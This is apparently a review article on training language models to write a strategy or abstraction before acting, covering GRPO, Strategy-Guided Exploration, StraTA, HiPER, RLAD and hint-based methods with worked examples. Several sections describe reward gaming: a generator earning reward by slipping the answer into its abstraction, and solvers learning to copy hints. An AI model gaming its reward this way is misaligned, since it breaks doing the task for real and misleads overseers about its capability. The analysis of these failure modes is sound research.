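# Stating a Strategy Before Acting: Reinforcement Learning for Language Models and the Risks of Self-Produced Plans

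## What it means to state a strategy before acting

In recent work on training language models, a strategy is a short text in which a model describes the approach to take before it answers or acts. The model then generates the answer or action with that text in its input, which researchers call conditioning on the strategy. For example, suppose an agent operating a phone has to create a note whose name ends in .txt. It has opened the new-file dialogue and typed the name, but the dialogue still shows .md as the file type. The agent writes something like "open the file-type menu" and then taps the menu.

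The case comes from *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration* (Szot, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2026), which drew 16 actions from a small vision model for this one screenshot. Under regular sampling, the taps clustered at slightly different points on the extension in the name field, where they could not succeed because only the menu changes the file type. Under Strategy-Guided Exploration, the paper's method for making the written strategies more varied, the taps spread over the dialogue, each following a different strategy. Many were still wrong, but the model now tried the menu too. One screenshot is weak evidence, but it illustrates the assumption behind these methods that varying the stated aims reaches more outcomes than varying the actions themselves.

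### The reinforcement learning underneath

A language model produces text one *token* (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Reinforcement learning treats the model as a *policy*, written π, which assigns a probability to every possible output given an input. *StraTA* (Xue, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent's policy at two equivalent levels, tokens and actions, since a single action, such as a tap at given coordinates, is itself a string of tokens. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes outputs that are only text from outputs that query a tool or change the environment. A strategy is only text, so writing "open the file-type menu" can affect the phone only by influencing the tokens that follow.

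A *rollout* is one complete attempt at a task, from first output to final reward. The reward is usually an *outcome reward*, a score given only at the end. Here it is 1 if the note exists with the right name and 0 otherwise, so the agent gets no signal about which of its twenty taps mattered.

*Temperature* controls how random the sampling is. The sampling program divides the model's raw score for each candidate token by the temperature before turning the scores into probabilities. If two candidates have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 at temperature 1, the less likely one falls to about 0.04 at temperature 0.7 and rises to about 0.14 at 1.2. Szot and colleagues sampled strategies at 1.2 and everything else at 0.7 in most of their experiments.

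A common yardstick for variety is *pass@k*, the share of problems that at least one of k attempts solves. Qu, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *RLAD*, estimate it from n attempts of which c are correct as

$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k},$$

which is the chance that a random pick of k attempts out of the n includes a success. One success in four attempts gives a pass@1 of 0.25 and a pass@2 of 0.5.

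Most of the methods in this area train with GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. Earlier methods train a second network, the critic, to predict how well an attempt ought to go. GRPO drops the critic and compares attempts with each other. The policy makes a group of G attempts at the same task, and attempt i with reward r_i receives the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

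Suppose the phone agent makes four attempts and earns 1, 0, 0, 0. The mean is 0.25. *Nudging the Boundaries of LLM Reasoning* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2025) divides the sum of squared deviations by G, the number of attempts, which gives a standard deviation of about 0.433. The successful attempt gets an advantage of 0.75/0.433, or about 1.73, and each failure gets −0.25/0.433, or about −0.58. Every token in an attempt receives that attempt's advantage, so training makes all the tokens in the success more probable and all the tokens in the failures less probable, including any sensible tokens in the failures.

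Dividing by the standard deviation also makes a rare success count for more. A single success among sixteen attempts gets an advantage of about 3.87. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists this among the method's biases, noting that questions the model gets right or wrong on nearly every attempt produce larger advantages.

If all four attempts fail, every reward and the mean are 0, so every numerator is 0 and the reward doesn't push the model in any direction. The same happens when all four succeed. *DAPO* (2025), a widely used variant of GRPO, filters out both kinds of group and keeps sampling until the batch contains only mixed ones. This keeps every batch informative but requires extra sampling. A task that the model always fails stays in the dataset and can come up again, but the model learns nothing from it until a group of attempts contains a success.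 Exploration for these models is therefore largely the problem of getting that first success. Groups with no success are normal on hard tasks. If an agent succeeds once in a hundred attempts, about 85 per cent of its groups of sixteen will contain no success.

The objective can also include a *KL penalty*, which grows as the model's output distribution moves away from that of a reference model, normally the model training started from. *DeepSeekMath* applied it with a weight of 0.04. *DAPO* removes it, arguing that a model learning long reasoning has to move far from its starting point. With a KL penalty, a group in which every attempt fails still produces an update, but that update only pulls the model back towards the reference and provides no information about the task.

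### Where the strategy enters

Let o be what the agent observes, including its goal. Szot and colleagues write the agent's output in three parts. The agent draws a strategy s from a distribution S(s|o), then some intermediate reasoning y from π(y|s,o), then an action a from π(a|y,s,o). The probability of the whole output is the product

$$S(s \mid o)\;\pi(y \mid s, o)\;\pi(a \mid y, s, o).$$

S can be the same network as π under a different prompt and temperature, and in their method it is.

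Summing over all strategies and all reasoning gives

$$p(a \mid o) = \sum_{s}\sum_{y} S(s \mid o)\,\pi(y \mid s, o)\,\pi(a \mid y, s, o),$$

which is an ordinary distribution over actions. Some invented numbers make this concrete. Say the agent writes "open the file-type menu" one time in ten and then taps the menu nine times in ten, while under any other strategy it taps the menu one time in a hundred. The menu then gets tapped with probability 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.01, or 0.099. Under direct sampling, the model picks its action without a separate strategy step, and a model that taps the menu 9.9 per cent of the time in this way behaves identically on the screen. So the factorisation by itself adds no behaviour that a direct policy could not have. Writing text first may help the model work out its action, but free reasoning offers that as well. The evidence fits this reading: when Szot and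 colleagues added only the instruction to write a strategy to plain GRPO on coding problems, training went much the same and finished slightly higher, though their run without the instruction had a single random seed.

Two things do change, and the first is where the randomness enters. Raising the temperature on the action mostly moves the tap by a few pixels, while raising it on the strategy can change which control the agent goes for. If that lifts the frequency of the right strategy in the invented example from 10 to 30 per cent, the chance of tapping the menu rises from 0.099 to 0.277, and the chance that a group of four contains at least one such tap rises from about 34 to about 73 per cent. The group figure matters much more for GRPO than the average, because a group without a success gives no learning signal. The higher temperature also makes useless strategies more frequent, so the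 gain depends on the model being likely enough to sample the right one.

The second change concerns credit. The logarithm of the product above is a sum, with one term for the strategy, one for the reasoning and one for the action:

$$\log S(s \mid o) + \log \pi(y \mid s, o) + \log \pi(a \mid y, s, o).$$

Policy-gradient training works on this logarithm, so the trainer can multiply each term by its own advantage. Plain GRPO instead gives the whole attempt one advantage, so a sound strategy followed by a clumsy tap gets the same −0.58 as the tap. *HiPER* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) separates the terms for agents that pursue written subgoals. Its gradient has one term for the decision to change the subgoal, one for the new subgoal and one for the action. Each term compares the expected return after that decision with the expected return before it. This separation requires the trainer to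 identify which tokens make up the strategy.

### Strategies and their neighbours

A stated strategy is most similar to free *chain of thought*, the reasoning text that a model produces before answering. In a chain of thought, the model may compare several approaches, do arithmetic and reverse earlier conclusions, and two different chains often end in the same action. Szot and colleagues say that a strategy should be concise and that different strategies should lead to non-overlapping sets of actions. Because the strategy is separate from the rest of the output, a trainer can also sample it at its own temperature or reuse it across several attempts.

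A person may supply a plan with the same wording as the model's, and the solver (the model in its role of producing the answer or actions) conditions on it in the same way. But S(s|o) is then absent because the text is fixed, and no reward can improve how the model writes it. Qu and colleagues distinguish their strategies from retrieved text on similar grounds. Retrieval systems draw on a static collection, typically of human writing, whereas their model proposes a new text for each problem.

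Hints made with the known answer are harder to tell apart from strategies, since the model can write both. In the method of Chen and colleagues, the model sees a question with its correct answer, explains why the answer is right, and then uses that explanation to write a more abstract hint about the knowledge the problem needs. When every attempt at a question fails in training, the method starts a new group of attempts and gives the hint to all but one. The model gets no hints at test time. Unlike a strategy, which depends on o alone, such a hint also depends on the answer, which is unavailable for a new problem. Szot and colleagues left this method out of their comparison because their environments can check whether a task succeeded but have no reference solutions from which to make a hint.

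A network may also select a course of action internally without writing it down, so there is no text to sample or assign credit to.

These distinctions are less clear in practice. In AppWorld, a simulated set of apps that an agent operates through code, Szot and colleagues trained a reasoning model, which writes a marked block of thinking before each output, and they treated the entire block as the strategy. The prompt only asked the model to think about its next step and then write the code for it. Nothing required the thinking to be concise or to keep to one approach, although a limit of 768 tokens for thinking and code together kept it fairly short. The thinking is a strategy here only in how the method handles it. The model samples its thinking at a temperature of 1.2 and its code at 0.7, and during training it sometimes sees the thinking from an earlier attempt and has to improve on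 it.

So a strategy and a chain of thought can be the same text, distinguished by how the training procedure uses it. Success in AppWorld therefore supports the claim that varying the reasoning more than the action helps exploration. It is much weaker support for the claim that a short, separate statement of approach helps, because the model made no such statement.

### Three design choices

The methods differ in how long a strategy applies, whether one model both states the strategy and acts on it or two models split these roles, and how training assigns credit to the strategy.

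| Method | A strategy lasts for | Models | Credit for the strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLAD | one problem | two | its own reward: the solver's average success with it |
| Strategy-Guided Exploration | one step | one | the outcome of the whole attempt |
| StraTA | one episode | one | its own reward: the average outcome of the better attempts under it |
| HiPER | until the model replaces it | one | its own advantage, from a critic's estimates |

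How long a strategy applies matters mainly when an agent acts many times, since a mathematics problem with a single answer is one episode with one step. A new strategy at each step can respond to what just appeared on the screen, but it can't coordinate twenty steps. A single strategy for the whole episode can coordinate them, but it can't respond to what appears after it is written.

Letting the model decide when to replace a subgoal is an obvious compromise, but it requires supervision. In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Stable Temporal Abstraction for Language Model Agents*, Mohajer Hamidi, Cheng and colleagues (2026) used HiPER to train a model with 0.6 billion parameters. They found that on more than half of all turns, the model discarded a subgoal that had lasted only one turn. The subgoals had become labels for individual actions. They added a small penalty for replacing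 a subgoal too early and another for keeping it too long. Subgoals then lasted about four turns on average in ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, and the best success rate rose from 83.3 to 91.4 per cent. The size of that gain is uncertain because each method had only three training runs.

A single network can write the strategy and the action in one pass, with each part conditioning the next. Separate networks allow a strong planner to direct a cheaper actor, but the two must agree on the current state of the task. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Consistent Plan-Act for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks*, had a planner and an actor each report the state of a grid puzzle from the same observation. In 85 per cent of failed runs, the two reports contradicted each other at least once. Using the same model for both roles did not eliminate the problem. Two copies of Anthropic's Opus 5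 disagreed at 26.5 per cent of handovers, much more often than repeated samples within one role did. Splitting the work into roles therefore seems to cause some of the disagreement, whichever networks fill them.

Rewarding the strategy directly means judging it over several attempts, so one clumsy tap counts less against it. This requires either several attempts under the same strategy, as in StraTA, or a critic that can estimate their results. Strategy-Guided Exploration avoids the need for either by judging each strategy on a single attempt. A direct reward also carries a risk: if the strategy earns whatever the solver earns, the surest way to get a high score is to include the answer in the strategy.

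### Older relatives

The idea of committing to more than a single action is much older than language models. *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999) extended the notion of an action in reinforcement learning to include *options*, which are policies that run over a period of time and respond to events along the way. An option specifies where it may begin, how to act and when to stop. A written strategy specifies far less, so the solver has to work out from a sentence or a paragraph what to do and whether the job is finished. But there is no limit to the number of strategies that can be written, whereas the option methods that Peng and colleagues review use a fixed number of options. The practice of stating a strategy also comes from prompting. In plan-and-solve prompting, introduced in 2023, a model devises a plan and then carries it out, while in ReAct it alternates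 between reasoning and acting at every step. Both began as prompting methods that required no training. Many trained agents now use the ReAct format, and their reasoning receives credit when an attempt succeeds. But as Peng and colleagues observe, any plan in that reasoning stays implicit, so the training cannot credit it separately.

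## What makes a strategy useful without giving away the answer

RLAD's kind of strategy is an *abstraction*, a concise statement of a procedure or fact that helps with a problem. Qu and colleagues define a good abstraction by its effect on the solver. Let x be the problem, z the abstraction and y* the correct answer, and let Acc be 1 when the solver's output y ends in the correct answer and 0 otherwise. Then z is good if

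$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x, z)}\big[\mathrm{Acc}(y, y^*)\big] \;>\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\mathrm{Acc}(y, y^*)\big].$$

The inequality means that the solver must be right more often with z in its input than without it. If the solver solves a problem in 30 per cent of attempts alone and in 45 per cent with z, z is good. z doesn't have to be true or help with any other problem. Whether z is good also depends on the solver, so the same text can be good for one model and bad for another.

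The full answer passes this test, because a solver that reads "the answer is 237" can copy the number, and no legitimate advice will raise its accuracy more. The definition therefore needs a second condition, that z must not contain the answer or so much of the solution that the solver has nothing left to solve. Qu and colleagues enforce this separately, with instructions and checks. Checking for the answer itself is fairly easy, but deciding when a text contains too much of the solution is much harder.

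### Making and checking the first abstractions

To build the generator's first training set, Qu and colleagues had models from Qwen3, Alibaba's family of open-weight models, write several attempts at each problem. Then o4-mini, a stronger reasoning model from OpenAI, summarised the useful patterns in those attempts. A summary can include approaches that failed as well as ones that worked. They kept only the abstractions that raised the success rate of another model, GPT-4.1-mini, which amounts to using the inequality as a filter. This filter is noisy when the samples are small. If a solver succeeds half the time and the abstraction has no effect, eight attempts with the abstraction will still have more successes than eight without it about 40 per cent of the time.

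Two checks test whether an abstraction gives away the answer. In the first, the base model receives the abstraction without the problem and answers 16 times, and every answer must be wrong. The model can hardly solve a problem it hasn't seen, so a correct answer would almost certainly have come from the abstraction. In the second, a judge model reads the abstraction and looks for the answer.

### The divisors of 2025

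Qu and colleagues illustrate their method with a competition problem. Let A be the set of positive divisors of 2025, and choose a subset B of A at random. The probability that B is non-empty and has a least common multiple of 2025 is m/n in lowest terms. What is m + n?

Their abstraction generator proposed describing each divisor by its *exponent vector*, the list of each prime's exponent in its factorization. For example, 45 is 3² × 5¹, so its vector is (2, 1). A least common multiple takes the highest power of each prime, so the condition on B becomes a condition on the largest exponent of each prime. In its printed working, the solver refers to the abstraction as "the cheatsheet", factors 2025 and restates the problem as counting subsets, which can be done by standard inclusion-exclusion.

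| Step | Result | Who supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Describe divisors by their exponents | each divisor becomes a vector | abstraction |
| Restate the condition on the least common multiple | for each prime, the largest exponent in B equals the exponent in the target | abstraction |
| Factor 2025 | 3⁴ × 5², so the vectors are (a, b) with a from 0 to 4 and b from 0 to 2 | solver |
| Count divisors and subsets | 15 divisors, 2¹⁵ = 32,768 subsets | solver |
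| Count the subsets that meet the condition | 27,904 | solver |
| Reduce the fraction and add | 109/128, so 237 | solver |

The fifth step is the longest. B needs at least one divisor with a = 4 and at least one with b = 2. Twelve of the fifteen divisors have a below 4, so 2¹² = 4,096 subsets fail on the prime 3. Ten have b below 2, so 2¹⁰ = 1,024 subsets fail on the prime 5. Eight divisors fall short on both counts, and the 2⁸ = 256 subsets built from them appear in both totals, so the solver has to add them back once:

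$$32{,}768 - 4{,}096 - 1{,}024 + 256 = 27{,}904.$$

This removes the empty set, among other subsets. The abstraction thus supplies the change of view, arguably the least routine part, but leaves all the counting to the solver, with no reference to 2025 or inclusion-exclusion.

It also includes a small illustration, which is wrong. The illustration uses the primes 2 and 5, a target of 2³ × 5² = 200, and the vectors (0,0), (1,1), (2,2) and (3,3). No subset of these has a least common multiple of 200, because the only vector with three 2s also has three 5s. According to the illustration, a valid subset must contain (3,0), (0,2) or (3,2), but none of these is on its list. The requirement would be false even if all the divisors of 200 were allowed, since 40 and 50, with vectors (3,1) and (1,2), have a least common multiple of 200. The solver used the description and not the illustration, so the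 mistake did no visible harm. But neither the definition nor the leakage checks would have caught it, because none of them tests whether an abstraction is true.

### What the leakage checks miss

Now imagine a different abstraction for the same problem: "If a number has exactly two prime factors, with exponents a and b, then the share of subsets of its divisors whose least common multiple is that number is

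$$1 - 2^{-(b+1)} - 2^{-(a+1)} + 2^{-(a+b+1)}."$$

With this invented abstraction, the solver only has to factor 2025, substitute the exponents 4 and 2 for a and b, get 109/128, and add 109 and 128. The abstraction would pass both checks, because a model that can't see the problem has no values for a and b, and a judge looking for 237 won't find it. But whoever wrote the formula had already solved the problem except for putting in the numbers.

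The 16 attempts are also a weak statistical test. If a model could recover the answer from an abstraction once in twenty tries on average, the abstraction would still pass 44 per cent of the time. And a stronger model than the one used in the check might recover it more often.

Still, the formula is true of every number with two prime factors, so it is real mathematical knowledge, and an abstraction that supplies most of the solution isn't necessarily a leak. In an earlier version of the work, *Learning to Discover Abstractions for LLM Reasoning*, Qu, Singh and colleagues give an abstraction for telling real banknotes from fakes by measurements of their images. It is a decision rule that first predicts "fake" if the variance is above 4 and "original" if it is below −3, then applies thresholds to other measurements. With it, the accuracy of GPT-4o-mini rose from 45 to 100 per cent. The model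 has little left to do except compare numbers, but the rule also works on banknotes it wasn't written for. With a single mathematics problem, it is harder to know whether the generator has found a general method or has solved this problem and removed the numbers. Trying the abstraction on similar problems would help to settle this, but neither check does so.

### When abstractions help

Before any reinforcement learning, Qu and colleagues tested abstractions on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and on GSMPlus, a harder variant. The solvers were Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The earlier version gives the relative changes in accuracy, in per cent, for short and long abstractions written by o4-mini:

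| Solver | GSM8K, short | GSM8K, long | GSMPlus, short | GSMPlus, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | −1.05 | −4.65 | +1.06 | +1.65 |
| 1.7 billion | +4.05 | +7.97 | +0.35 | +6.54 |
| 4 billion | −1.26 | +8.09 | −2.71 | +6.98 |

Long abstractions clearly helped the two larger solvers. The smallest got worse on one benchmark and slightly better on the other, presumably because it couldn't use the advice. Short abstractions had no consistent effect.

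The printed examples suggest why. In one problem, a train 125 metres long takes 10 seconds to pass a man running at 15 km/h in the same direction. The short hint is to consider the difference in speed between the train and the man. A solver that can finish the problem from there (the difference is 12.5 metres per second, or 45 km/h, so the train travels at 60 km/h) probably didn't need the hint. But a longer abstraction can also contain more of the solution, so we can't tell from these figures whether the gain from length comes from better guidance or from giving away more of the answer.

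The same experiment also tested abstractions that the small models wrote for themselves, which is closer to how the rest of this field works. With abstractions from a model of its own size, the 1.7-billion-parameter model gained 2.61 per cent on GSM8K and 2.48 per cent on GSMPlus. The 4-billion-parameter model gained 1.09 per cent on one benchmark and lost 2.96 per cent on the other, and the smallest model lost on both. These models therefore seem to have mostly lacked the skill to write useful abstractions before training.

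The gains were larger on ARC-AGI, a family of puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule from a few example grids. Qu and colleagues used 90 puzzles, drawn equally from two versions of the benchmark and a related set called BARC. They fine-tuned the abstraction generator on human descriptions of puzzles, expanded with synthetic ones, and left the solver, Qwen3-4B, unchanged. With abstractions, pass@1 rose from 14.0 to 18.0 per cent, and pass@16 rose from 24.7 to 33.2 per cent, or about eight more puzzles. The gain was about twice as large with sixteen attempts as with one, as one would expect if abstractions lead the solver to try different rules.

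The broadest test covered 37 classification tasks in areas such as medicine, law and web security. For each task, o4-mini wrote ten abstractions, and GPT-4o-mini answered with each one in its prompt. Mean accuracy rose from 0.50 without an abstraction to 0.68 averaged over the ten, and to 0.80 with the best of the ten. The 0.68 is the better guide to what a user would get, because the best abstraction was the one that scored highest on the test set itself, and some of its lead is luck. Most scores are multiples of 0.05, which suggests test sets of about twenty items, where one extra correct answer raises accuracy by 0.05.

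On six of the 37 tasks, however, the average abstraction reduced accuracy. When the task was to predict whether water is safe to drink, accuracy fell from 0.65 to 0.38, and even the best of the ten abstractions reached only 0.50. In all 37 tasks, a strong outside model wrote the abstractions and a weaker one used them. The result is good evidence that useful abstractions exist in many fields, but it doesn't show that a model can write them for itself.

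### Hints written from the known answer

A writer who already knows the answer has a much easier job, and also many more chances to leak it. Chen and colleagues, whose model writes such hints for use in training only, compared four kinds of hint in order of how much they disclose:

- an abstract cue about the knowledge needed
- the first quarter of a worked solution
- an explanation of why the answer is correct
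- the answer itself.

Accuracy at test time fell at each step down the list. The prompt that gave the answer told the model to reason for itself and not accept the answer blindly, but the model often learned to copy it, which didn't help once the hints were gone.

Even the abstract cues had to be used sparingly. A Llama model with 3 billion parameters scored 56.92 per cent on MATH 500, a set of competition-style problems, after plain GRPO. It scored 58.04 when hints were added only after GRPO had stopped improving and only for questions the model had failed completely. When every question came with a hint at that stage, the score dropped to 53.09. Hints from o4-mini led to an average of 39.31 over six benchmarks, against 37.49 for the model's own hints. But in *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning* (2026), hints that the model wrote afresh during training did about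 as well as hints from GPT-5, averaging 56.7 against 55.9 at the first of three hint levels and 56.4 against 56.5 at the second.

An RLAD abstraction is useful if it raises accuracy while the solver can see it, whereas a hint in Chen and colleagues' method is useful if it raises accuracy later, when the solver can't see it. Chen and colleagues' hint writer always has the answer and could leak it. RLAD's trained generator would have to solve the problem before it could leak an answer, and that answer could be wrong.

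Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning*, replace the yes-or-no question of leakage with a measure of degree. For a correct attempt τ that the solver made with hint h, they define *hint reliance* as

$$\rho(\tau) = \log \pi(\tau \mid x, h) - \log \pi(\tau \mid x).$$

An attempt's dependence on the hint is near zero if the solver was about as likely to write the attempt without the hint, and large if it would have been very unlikely to. In the paper's example, a solver fails to simplify an expression. Advising it to try factoring suggests something it might have thought of, but telling it that x² − 5x + 6 = (x − 2)(x − 3) does the step for it.

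The measure comes with a guarantee. Let p be the success rate without the hint, p_h the rate with it, and ρ_c the average reliance of the correct hinted attempts. Each attempt's probability is the chance of being correct times the chance of this particular attempt among the correct ones. Taking logs and averaging gives

$$\rho_c = \log\frac{p_h}{p} + D_{\mathrm{KL}},$$

where the last term measures how far the hint changes the mix of correct attempts. That term is never negative, so p is at least p_h × exp(−ρ_c). If a hint brings success to 50 per cent with a reliance of 1, the solver must already succeed at least 18 per cent of the time alone. With a reliance of 5, the guarantee shrinks to about 0.3 per cent. In practice Xia and colleagues divide reliance by the length of the attempt, so the figure they train on no longer carries this guarantee.

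A separate model was trained to write hints from the question, a failed attempt and the reference solution. In one version, it was rewarded only when the solver's group of attempts at a problem included both successes and failures. The solver's reliance on the hints rose steadily during training, and the hints became longer and more mathematical than in a second version that also penalised reliance. For a problem about a moving line segment, the unpenalised model wrote a 108-word hint that set up the coordinates and equations, while the penalised model suggested in 18 words that the solver introduce a parameter and then eliminate it. The longer hint gave a higher success rate on that problem, 0.38 against 0.13. But the solver trained with the penalised hint writer did better without hints. For a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, it averaged 44.2 per cent on six mathematics benchmarks,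 against 42.7 per cent without the penalty.

Low reliance doesn't guarantee that a hint conceals the answer. Another problem asks for the shorter diagonal of a trapezoid with parallel sides of 33 and 21 and other sides of 10 and 14. The penalised model's hint mentions a triangle with sides 14, 12 and 10 and a result "just above 25". The diagonal is exactly 25. The method is supposed to reject hints that give away the answer, but this one nearly does. Reliance per token can stay low in such cases because a leaked number may affect only a few tokens at the end of a long solution.

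### Four types, and the rise of the blind procedure

Qu and colleagues had a language model sort RLAD's abstractions into four types:

- **Caution alert:** a warning, for instance to discard any solution that makes a denominator zero.
- **Productive launchpoint:** a promising first move, such as turning "twice as many" into x = 2y.
- **Blind-follow trajectory:** a procedure the solver can carry out without further insight, such as finding the number of digits in y by rounding log₁₀ y down and adding 1.
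- **Structural shortcut:** an observation that replaces several steps, such as writing the same radius in two ways and setting the expressions equal.

After training with RLAD, the share of blind procedures rose noticeably. The generator may have learned to write abstractions that a small solver can use, or it may have started to solve the problem in the hint. Either would increase its reward, which is the solver's success rate.

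The classifier is instructed not to choose the blind-follow type if solving the problem needs further reasoning, but it is given only the abstraction, not the problem. It can therefore recognise text that looks like a recipe, but it can't determine whether the recipe leaves anything to solve or is safe to follow.

In one of the earlier version's own examples, the blind-follow abstraction points to the right method, but a solver that follows it blindly can easily go wrong. The problem is to find the smallest prime p such that p plus its inverse leaves remainder 25 when divided by 143, and the abstraction recommends the quadratic formula in modular arithmetic. The formula requires a square root of 49. A solver that uses only 7 and −7 gets the remainders 16 and 9, and the smallest prime with either of them is 1,153. But because 143 is 11 × 13, 49 has two more square roots, 59 and −59, which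 give the remainders 42 and 126 and lead to the correct answer, 269.

On balance, the printed examples favour the kinder reading. The digit formula, and another that relates a mean to its total, are ordinary textbook facts that apply far beyond one problem. However, a few chosen examples are weak evidence about the whole distribution, and Xia and colleagues' experiment shows that a hint writer can start doing the solver's work when nothing in its reward discourages it. The comparison is imperfect because their hint writer had the reference solution, while RLAD's generator sees only the problem. Tracking hint reliance during RLAD's training would help to decide between the two readings. It would also help to give the trained generator's abstractions to a solver along with similar problems that have different numbers, since a general method should still help there and a solution to the original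 problem mostly shouldn't.

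## Training the strategy generator and the solver together

RLAD trains two language models, an abstraction generator and a solver, and the reward for each depends on the other. The generator gets no reward for a useful abstraction if the solver ignores it, and the solver doesn't benefit from reading unhelpful abstractions. Qu and colleagues call this a cooperative two-player game. Much of their method aims to prevent one model from making the other irrelevant.

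### The training procedure

The generator starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which it learns to reproduce the o4-mini abstractions that passed the filtering and leakage checks. It goes through these examples five times. Without this step, a small Qwen model would probably have written too few useful abstractions to learn from. The solver, Qwen3-1.7B, skips this step because Qu and colleagues found that the base Qwen3 models already used abstractions well.

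Training then alternates between the two models. The generator writes abstractions for one set of problems, the solver attempts those problems with the abstractions in its input, and the trainer updates the generator. The trainer then draws abstractions for a different set of problems from the updated generator and updates the solver. In the earlier version of the work, Qu and colleagues say they keep the two sets separate to avoid overfitting.

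The generator's reward for an abstraction z on problem x is the solver's success rate with it:

$$r_{\text{gen}}(x, z) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{sol}}(\cdot \mid x, z)}\big[\mathrm{Acc}(y, y^*)\big].$$

If the solver succeeds in 6 of 16 attempts with z, the estimated reward is 0.375. The solver's reward for an output y is

$$r_{\text{sol}}(x, z, y) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } z = \varnothing \\ \mathrm{Acc}(y, y^*) & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

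where z = ∅ means that the prompt contains the problem but no abstraction. The solver therefore earns nothing for a correct answer to a bare problem. This odd-looking rule is meant to make it use the abstractions.

The generator's reward is the solver's accuracy with the abstraction, but a good abstraction is defined by comparing that accuracy with the solver's accuracy without it. Suppose one abstraction lowers accuracy on an easy problem from 95 to 90 per cent, while another raises accuracy on a hard problem from 5 to 30 per cent. The harmful abstraction gets a reward of 0.90 and the helpful one gets 0.30. This does no damage if the trainer only compares abstractions for the same problem, since the unaided accuracy is the same for all of them, but it would if the trainer kept every abstraction above a fixed score.

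Estimating the generator's reward takes a lot of computation. Comparing 16 abstractions per problem, with 16 attempts to judge each, would require 256 solutions per problem, while the solver's own training uses 16 per prompt. Qu and colleagues didn't have the computing power to do this continuously, so they used rejection fine-tuning, which scores a large batch of abstractions and then fine-tunes the generator on the successful ones. This method is offline, meaning that the generator learns from abstractions collected earlier. It learns to imitate the successful abstractions but isn't directly trained to avoid the failed ones, and the solver may have changed since the abstractions were scored.

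The solver learns online, from fresh attempts, using parts of the DAPO recipe. Every token in a batch counts equally, so tokens in long solutions aren't weighted less. The trainer stops pushing a token's probability up once it reaches 1.5 times the old value, and stops pushing it down once it falls to 0.8 times. The looser upper limit gives unlikely tokens more room to become common. The solver also follows a *curriculum*. The trainer sorts problems by how often the base model solves them, starts with the easy ones and a limit of about 8,000 tokens, and then moves to the medium ones. The hard problems are kept for testing.

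### Three ways the pair can fail

Qu and colleagues describe three ways that training with these rewards can fail. The generator may learn to solve the problem itself, which earns a high reward but doesn't produce a real abstraction. The solver may be so strong that it always succeeds, or so weak that it never does, whatever the abstraction. The solver may also ignore the abstraction, even when it is useful. The earlier version attributes all three failures to an imbalance between the models, in which one overwhelms the learning signal for the other.

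The training signal can disappear even when the solver still fails sometimes. If one abstraction gives a success rate of 97 per cent and another 98, the trainer needs about 2,000 attempts with each to tell them apart with reasonable confidence, and a ranking based on 16 attempts is mostly noise.

RLAD relies on the leakage checks to prevent the first failure. It has no specific remedy for a solver that is too weak or too strong, although the curriculum probably helps by starting with problems where at least some attempts succeed. The change to the solver's reward addresses only the case where the solver ignores abstractions.

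### Mixing in prompts without an abstraction

The solver trains on a mixture of prompts with abstractions and bare prompts. On a bare prompt, the trainer sets the advantage of every attempt to zero but keeps the KL penalty. In simplified form, with β as the weight of the penalty, the solver maximises

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Acc}] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x, z)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x, z)\big) \quad \text{with an abstraction,}$$

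$$-\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big) \quad \text{without one.}$$

The solver can earn reward only when the prompt includes an abstraction. Without one, it does best by answering exactly as the reference model would. Qu and colleagues conclude that the solver can do well on both kinds of prompt only by learning to use the abstraction.

The trick requires two changes to DAPO as published. The first is to restore the KL penalty, which DAPO drops, because a bare prompt would have no effect on the solver without it. The second is to exempt bare prompts from DAPO's filter, which removes groups whose attempts all succeed or all fail and could otherwise discard bare prompts for having identical rewards.

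The conclusion doesn't follow, however, because the training signal separates prompts with an abstraction from prompts without one, and doesn't separate one abstraction from another. Imagine a solver that copies the reference model on bare prompts but reasons more carefully whenever it sees an abstraction, whatever the abstraction says:

$$\pi(y \mid x, \varnothing) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x), \qquad \pi(y \mid x, z) = g(y \mid x) \ \text{ for every } z \neq \varnothing.$$

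Here g is the more careful way of solving. This solver incurs no penalty on bare prompts and gets all the reward that g can earn. The generator then gets the same reward whatever it writes, so it can't learn from that reward. The abstraction only triggers g, and its content matters no more than if the solver had ignored it.

Giving the solver abstractions written for other problems would test whether it uses their content. If its accuracy stayed just as high, the content wouldn't matter. Qu and colleagues paired solutions with unrelated abstractions when they measured adherence, but they report no accuracy for that condition. Mismatched abstractions could also improve the training. If the trainer gave no reward on prompts that contained them but kept the KL penalty, the solver would have to distinguish relevant text from irrelevant text.

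One result suggests that the content matters. When Qu and colleagues gave the trained generator's abstractions to o4-mini, its pass@1 rose from 80.38 to 85.83 per cent and its pass@4 from 84.77 to 90.00. The model can't have learned to treat the abstractions as a switch, because it had never been through RLAD's solver training. A strong model might answer more carefully after any extra advice, though, and Qu and colleagues didn't test irrelevant advice for comparison.

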